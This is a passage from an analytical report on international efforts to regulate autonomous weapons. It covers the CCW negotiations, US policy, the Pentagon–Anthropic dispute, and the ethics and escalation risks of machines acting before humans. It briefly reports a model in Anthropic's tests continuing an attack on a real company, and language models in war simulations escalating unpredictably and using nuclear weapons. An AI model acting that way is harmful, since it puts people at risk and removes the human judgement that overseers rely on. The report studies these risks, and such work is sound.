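Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant direct control. It also said that nothing in the text should restrict legitimate research or oblige states to share source code or training data. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty containing many of the detailed rules on attacks, and does not want the text to bind it to those rules indirectly.

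India, like Russia and Turkey, supports the American preference for something closer to guidelines, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). India has argued at the UN General Assembly that a binding treaty would be premature and that a separate process there would duplicate the CCW's work.

Several of these governments have an interest in the outcome because their industries make such weapons. But Singapore's example would be a problem for a strict rule no matter who raised it.

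### The case for one

Austria argues that new technology has created problems the existing rules did not anticipate, and that states have added to the law before, as with the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. It fears that without common rules, each government will interpret the law in its own way. The United States complains that states understand "control" differently, but Brazil reasonably replies that diplomats are there to agree on a meaning.

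Supporters also worry about accountability. Panama's delegate said human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon does something that would otherwise be a war crime.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two further rules:

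- States may not develop or use autonomous weapons that target people, including weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact.
- States may use other autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The first rule is partly meant to protect fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire such weapons. It illustrates the second rule with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it, but a weapon programmed to recognise the bus could still strike it afterwards. A tank is a much safer choice of target because it stays a military object.

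These rules would be easier to apply than a general requirement of control. The ban on targeting people would cover the drones near Bakhmut even if their software could recognise soldiers perfectly. The restriction to objects that are military by nature would rule out striking the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. But existing law already prohibits deliberately striking a civilian petrol station, so a new rule would not necessarily have stopped that attack.

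### Why one state can block the rest

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states that want to start negotiating a treaty, 70 of them among the 128 parties to the CCW. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 states, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 70 parties that want negotiations are a majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can still block a decision to negotiate.

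According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (Its 2003 protocol deals with clearing up explosives after a war.) Even holding meetings can be difficult. The 2025 annual meeting was planned for three days but lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

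But the rule also gives major military powers a reason to take part. Supporters of the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions avoided a veto by negotiating outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and India have not joined either treaty.

The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, but these resolutions are not binding.

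| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. In October 2026, 163 states supported a new resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. In a statement quoted by Anews, the ICRC described the new resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

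### What the September text changed

A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a draft known as the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows what the group had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025.

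Officially, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but the chair had said he would "stop the clock" that evening, and the talks went on into the night. According to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), the text was not made public when states adopted it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, now lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The December draft's definition covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The final definition is also based on what a weapon can do, and the chair said the group had rejected proposals to define weapons by their purpose.

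According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he also said that the definition applies if people give the weapon a category of targets and it selects which objects to attack. It apparently does not apply if people have themselves identified a specific group, such as a particular formation. On that reading, a drone locked on to one truck is not an autonomous weapon, but Harpy is, and the Zaporizhzhia drone probably is too if its software selected what to hit at the petrol station.

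The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final phrase is "control and human judgement", which applies "human" only to judgement. Israel and the United Kingdom welcomed the change. The British delegate argued that human judgement is essential, but that human mechanisms are only part of the control an army needs. Greece and Canada preferred the original order but said they could accept the new one. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged states to apply "human" to both control and judgement.

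The change could let a state count an automatic boundary or timer as control if a person had judged it adequate beforehand. That would be reasonable for a ship's defences but much less so for a weapon searching a city, so the wording matters less than the measures that go with it.

**Limits on use.** Under the December draft, states were to make sure that the people responsible for a weapon could anticipate and control its effects. States could do this by limiting the types of targets, the duration and area of the attack, and the number of engagements. The last limit matters because time and area limits alone would not stop a swarm from making fifty attacks in an hour.

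In the final week, the ICRC asked for the phrase "number of engagements" to be restored to the text, and said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked for the same. States also disagreed about how much choice to leave armies. Canada did not think they were obliged to take every measure, while the ICRC considered all of the measures the minimum.

The December draft asked states to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a jammed drone that can't receive an order to stop could still meet the requirement if it had a timer that shut it down. Human Rights Watch listed deactivation among the measures in the draft at the start of the final week.

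### Who took out the safeguards?

Several of the deleted safeguards were also missing from the December draft. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the removal of wording on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability from an earlier version, and that wording was back by July.

| Safeguard | December 2025 | July 2026 | Final report, as described by critics |
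|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable | Absent | Present | Removed |
| Traceable and explainable | Absent | Present | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Present | Present | Removed |

The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats removed the wording on predictability, reliability and ethics, along with a requirement for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. According to a summary by IANS, the Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed-door talks. The two delegations reportedly spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after the organisers switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to the Post.

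The December draft did not explicitly require people to review targets. Its closest provision called for a person to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

Other accounts support part of the Post's story. Two diplomatic sources told Le Poidevin on the last day that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Human Rights Watch also says the two countries weakened the text. Austria complained of last-minute changes by "a few delegations" without naming them. Together, these accounts are good evidence that the United States and Russia led the effort, but the claim that they removed these particular safeguards rests mainly on the Post.

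One delegate also argued, in a United Nations transcript, that terms like "predictable" and "explainable" were hard to use because they have separate technical meanings. The delegate said the important thing was for a system to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Diplomats could have written that into the text, so the difficulty doesn't fully explain the deletions.

Human Rights Watch says the final text also dropped references to design and development, and narrowed the applicable law to international humanitarian law. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is broader. The text still affirms that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law, and it restricts weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

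### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Ireland led a related plan that would have given negotiators 25 days in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

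States agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts can recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, but a single state could still block the recommendation.

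Observers differ about who was responsible. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, blamed the failure to agree on a treaty mandate on Russian objections. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) cites diplomats who said Russia's procedural objections had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. It also names the United States and Israel among the countries that opposed the demand for binding rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, while advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week.

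These accounts are compatible. Russia seems to have obstructed the conference most openly, but the United States opposed binding rules too. Washington had lobbied in September, when diplomats told Le Poidevin that it had asked at least six countries to back its position. One diplomat saw this as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners said the mandate had been watered down. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed only to keep talking for a fourteenth year. His criticism is a little harsh, because states now have to work out an instrument. But Austria had warned in September that more discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the remaining disputes, and two more years of talks will not change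 the consensus rule.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

Until there is a treaty, national policy determines much of what armies may build. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't set a fixed level or require a person to approve each target.

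An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before an armed service fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They examine whether the weapon can stay within the intended time and area, and whether it will stop or prompt an operator for input if it can't.

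The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, without selecting people as targets
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

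A drone that locks on to a target chosen by its pilot would fall under the first exemption, and Phalanx under the second. A weapon like Harpy would need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need, but the legal review still applies.

The 2023 directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include being traceable and reliable. If the Post's account is right, American diplomats removed from the UN text at least one standard the Pentagon had already set for itself. The United States may have objected mainly to making the standard international, or it may have wanted room to relax its own rules.

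President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The Pentagon had not released a revised version by late September, according to IANS.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also set limits, though a government may contest them. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence but said current AI models were not reliable enough to control them.

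The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The objection to supplier control is reasonable, because a company's rules can change with its management or finances, and voters have no say in them. But Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass the senior review, so permission for "any lawful purpose" could have covered the use Anthropic wanted to exclude. Anthropic's concern about reliability also looks more reasonable after its own tests, in which Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued the attack.

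On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with foreign suppliers that might spy on or sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts in March.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order and the designation challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, and neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

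## When should a machine be allowed to act before a human can answer?

Most people would let a car brake without asking, but would want a person to approve a strike on another person. A simple comparison of harms explains why, and shows when waiting for approval isn't worthwhile. It can't settle whether a machine should ever decide to kill someone, or what happens when two opponents both let their machines act first.

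### Weighing a mistake against a delay

Suppose a machine proposes an act and can either carry it out immediately or wait for a person's answer. Four quantities matter:

- **q** is the chance that the proposed act is mistaken.
- **c** is the share of such mistakes that a person would catch in time.
- **F** is the harm of a mistaken act.
- **D** is the harm of delaying a right one.

Waiting prevents harm only when the act is mistaken and the person catches it, so on average it prevents q × c × F. It does harm whenever the act was right, which comes to (1 − q) × D on average. Acting first therefore does less expected harm when

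**q × c × F < (1 − q) × D**

| Case | q | c | F | D | Harm that waiting prevents | Harm that waiting causes | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.005 | 99 | Act first |
| Strike on a person, good review | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Strike on a person, poor review | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Act first |

The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A late stop can kill, but a needless one is usually just a nuisance. With these figures, a needless stop would have to be nearly 20,000 times as harmful before it was worth asking a human first.

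The two strike cases differ only in the reviewer. Waiting loses its advantage in the second because the reviewer catches almost no mistakes; it breaks even when the reviewer catches 9 percent of them. The refusal rate of Claude Code's testers fell from about 17 to 5 percent during a session. A reviewer with the same decline would be worth waiting for at first but not later.

The example supports better review at least as much as it supports more autonomy. Acting first causes 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of expected harm. Waiting for the poor reviewer causes 10.4, with 9.5 from mistakes that get through and 0.9 from the delay. Waiting for the good reviewer causes 5.9. Removing the poor reviewer therefore reduces expected harm by 0.4 units, while replacing them with a good one reduces it by 4.5.

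The figure for q must be the share of proposed acts that are mistaken, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. For Patriot in Iraq, q was 2 of 11 engagements, not the tiny error rate per friendly flight. If a reviewer would catch half of those errors, acting first is better only if delaying a shot at a real missile does more than a ninth of the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. A ten-second delay might do no harm if the missile is a minute away, but a great deal if it is twelve seconds away.

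Engineers can also avoid the choice by reducing D, as they do when they make a driverless car brake first and ask afterwards.

### What the comparison leaves out

The formula assumes that a reviewer never refuses a right act. In practice people do, so waiting costs somewhat more than the formula allows.

It also treats each mistake separately. If one act in a hundred is mistaken, the mistakes could be scattered over a year or all happen on one morning after a faulty software update. The average harm might be the same, but hospitals can treat a few injured people a week much more easily than hundreds at once. Reviewers also struggle when many cases arrive together, as Waymo's did when thousands of traffic lights went dark.

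A large value for F implies that enough prompt successes can make up for a death. Many people would reject that, and even those who accept it should want a wider margin before an irreversible act, since the estimates of q and c may be wrong. But irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting, because the harm from a delay is also irreversible if the missile reaches the ship.

In war, the enemy can raise a machine's error rate. Troops who learn that a weapon attacks anything shaped like a truck can build decoys or park real trucks beside a school. An attacker can similarly misdirect an automatic cyber counterattack by forging addresses. The error rate measured on a test range may therefore be far lower than the rate in battle.

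### Is it wrong for a machine to decide to kill?

Some people would oppose autonomous killing even if q were zero. Peter Asaro argues in a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross* that nobody can legitimately delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. He compares the decision to a trial, where a just verdict requires someone to weigh the evidence and consider whether the rule fits the case. He thinks killing in war requires a person to do something similar.

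Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality. In later work he emphasised the victim's dignity. A person targeted by an algorithm becomes a set of data points, he argued, and has no chance to appeal to the humanity of whoever is about to kill them.

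The ICRC takes a similar position. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times in November 2026, it said it had urged states for years to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines".

Critics reply that armies already kill people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew fires at coordinates and may never see who is there, and the victims can't appeal to anyone's humanity either. Someone caught in a war might also care more about a lower risk of being killed by mistake than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

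This is a serious problem for the argument from the victim's point of view. It is less serious for Asaro's argument, because somebody still decided to fire the shell and could have refused. But somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so the difference may be one of degree. The objection is most convincing for weapons that search for people by description, because nobody considers whether those particular people should die. It hardly applies to a gun that shoots at missiles.

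If the dignity argument is right, some human decisions are wrong too. If an Israeli officer did approve a name after checking only that the target was a man, the officer gave him no more consideration than an algorithm would have.

### Could machines obey the law of war better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech thinks robots could eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is confirmed. It also doesn't get frightened or want revenge. He cites the USS Vincennes as an example of how stress can impair human judgement.

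Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, whose record is poor. He cites a survey of American troops in Iraq published in 2006. About 10 percent admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

Arkin proposes a safeguard called an "ethical governor", software that checks each strike against rules drawn from the law of war and blocks any strike that breaks them. He doesn't claim that such robots are ready, and he has supported a moratorium on using them until they can meet the standard.

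Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objected that no machine could reliably distinguish civilians from fighters, or judge whether the military value of an attack justified the expected civilian deaths. Better image recognition has since weakened part of this objection. Software may now recognise a rifle quite well, but the person carrying it could be a soldier, a farmer guarding sheep or a fighter trying to surrender, and this can affect whether that person is a lawful target.

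Even if Arkin is right about soldiers, his governor doesn't require a robot that fires by itself, because software that can block a robot's unlawful shot could also block a human's. On the Vincennes, a check that blocked the firing key while the airliner was climbing might have saved it. Requiring both a person's approval and a software check would keep most of the benefit Arkin describes, except when there is no time to ask the person.

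His case for robots that fire without human approval depends on whether they make fewer mistakes than people in the same conditions. Armies have not published the figures outsiders would need to compare the two.

### Do fast machines escalate?

A machine that acts sensibly by itself may do harm when other machines react to it. The best-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour.

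The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described in a joint report that September how a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company authorised the sale, but the program set the pace of selling by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began reselling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

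At 2:45:28 pm the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to rise. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, a few of them to one cent, and the exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the fund's sale caused, and US prosecutors later blamed part of it on a London trader who had placed orders he meant to cancel.

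The exchange had authorised the pause in advance, so it worked without anyone having to notice the crash. It lasted five seconds, which was too short for much human deliberation. Regulators have since added longer halts for individual shares and tightened the market-wide halts, which stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020. Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

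The comparison between financial trading and war is useful but limited, because no one can pause both sides of a battle or undo a strike the way an exchange can stop every trader at once and cancel trades afterwards.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which players directed forces with many autonomous systems in a future crisis pitting China against the United States and its allies. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND's researchers also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. This was one game among people who knew nobody would die, so it shows how escalation could happen but not how likely it is.

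Unmanned systems can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people would be disproportionate because the drone had no crew. But a person made that decision, and he had hours to think about it.

Other researchers have asked how language models would behave if they advised or replaced leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated countries. All five sometimes escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The two groups often agreed on broad strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario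 affected their choices.

The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to concede or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

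Payne's models played only against each other, so his results don't show whether people would have done better. A game that offers nuclear weapons as a move may also encourage players to use them. These simulations took place in turns, so they test a model's judgement but provide little evidence about speed. Their results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions about war, but weak evidence about what automated air defences would do in a crisis.

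### Keeping nuclear decisions with people

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

For nuclear weapons, F is so large that even an unreliable human check is worth having, unless a government believes that waiting would leave it unable to retaliate. Missile submarines reduce the pressure to act quickly because they would probably survive a first strike, so a leader who has them can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

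Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first such statement by the United States and China (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point.

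The commitment is narrow, though. Both leaders also spoke of developing military AI prudently, but they didn't say how either country could check the other's compliance. They didn't define human control either, so a president who had two minutes to approve a launch on a machine's advice would arguably meet the standard.

Trump and Xi reportedly reached a much broader agreement when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the evidence for it is weaker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). In the same interview, he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should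 involve humans, Bessent says*).

The first promise, taken literally, would require a person for every shot fired by an automatic ship defence, while the second would allow a drone to choose whom to attack as long as a person had launched the operation.

China's published account doesn't directly support either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article records no agreement on this and doesn't mention military decisions. Trump said only that they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

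Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. It sets no timetable and doesn't mention AI, though it would have been an obvious place to repeat the 2024 commitment and have Russia join it.

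At the weapons conference in Geneva that week, American diplomats said Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Guardian. Unlike the United States, China said it supported a new protocol or was open to one.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would have to decide which operations are "major" and what a person has to do to be "involved". The second question matters more as the pace of decisions increases. Antena 3 cites press investigations that found the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 20 officers shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Every decision would involve a human, even if none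 of the officers could judge the targets in that time.

A less publicised agreement might do more to slow a crisis. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If a machine fires by mistake, a quick call could give the other side a reason to hold back. But that depends on someone answering, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
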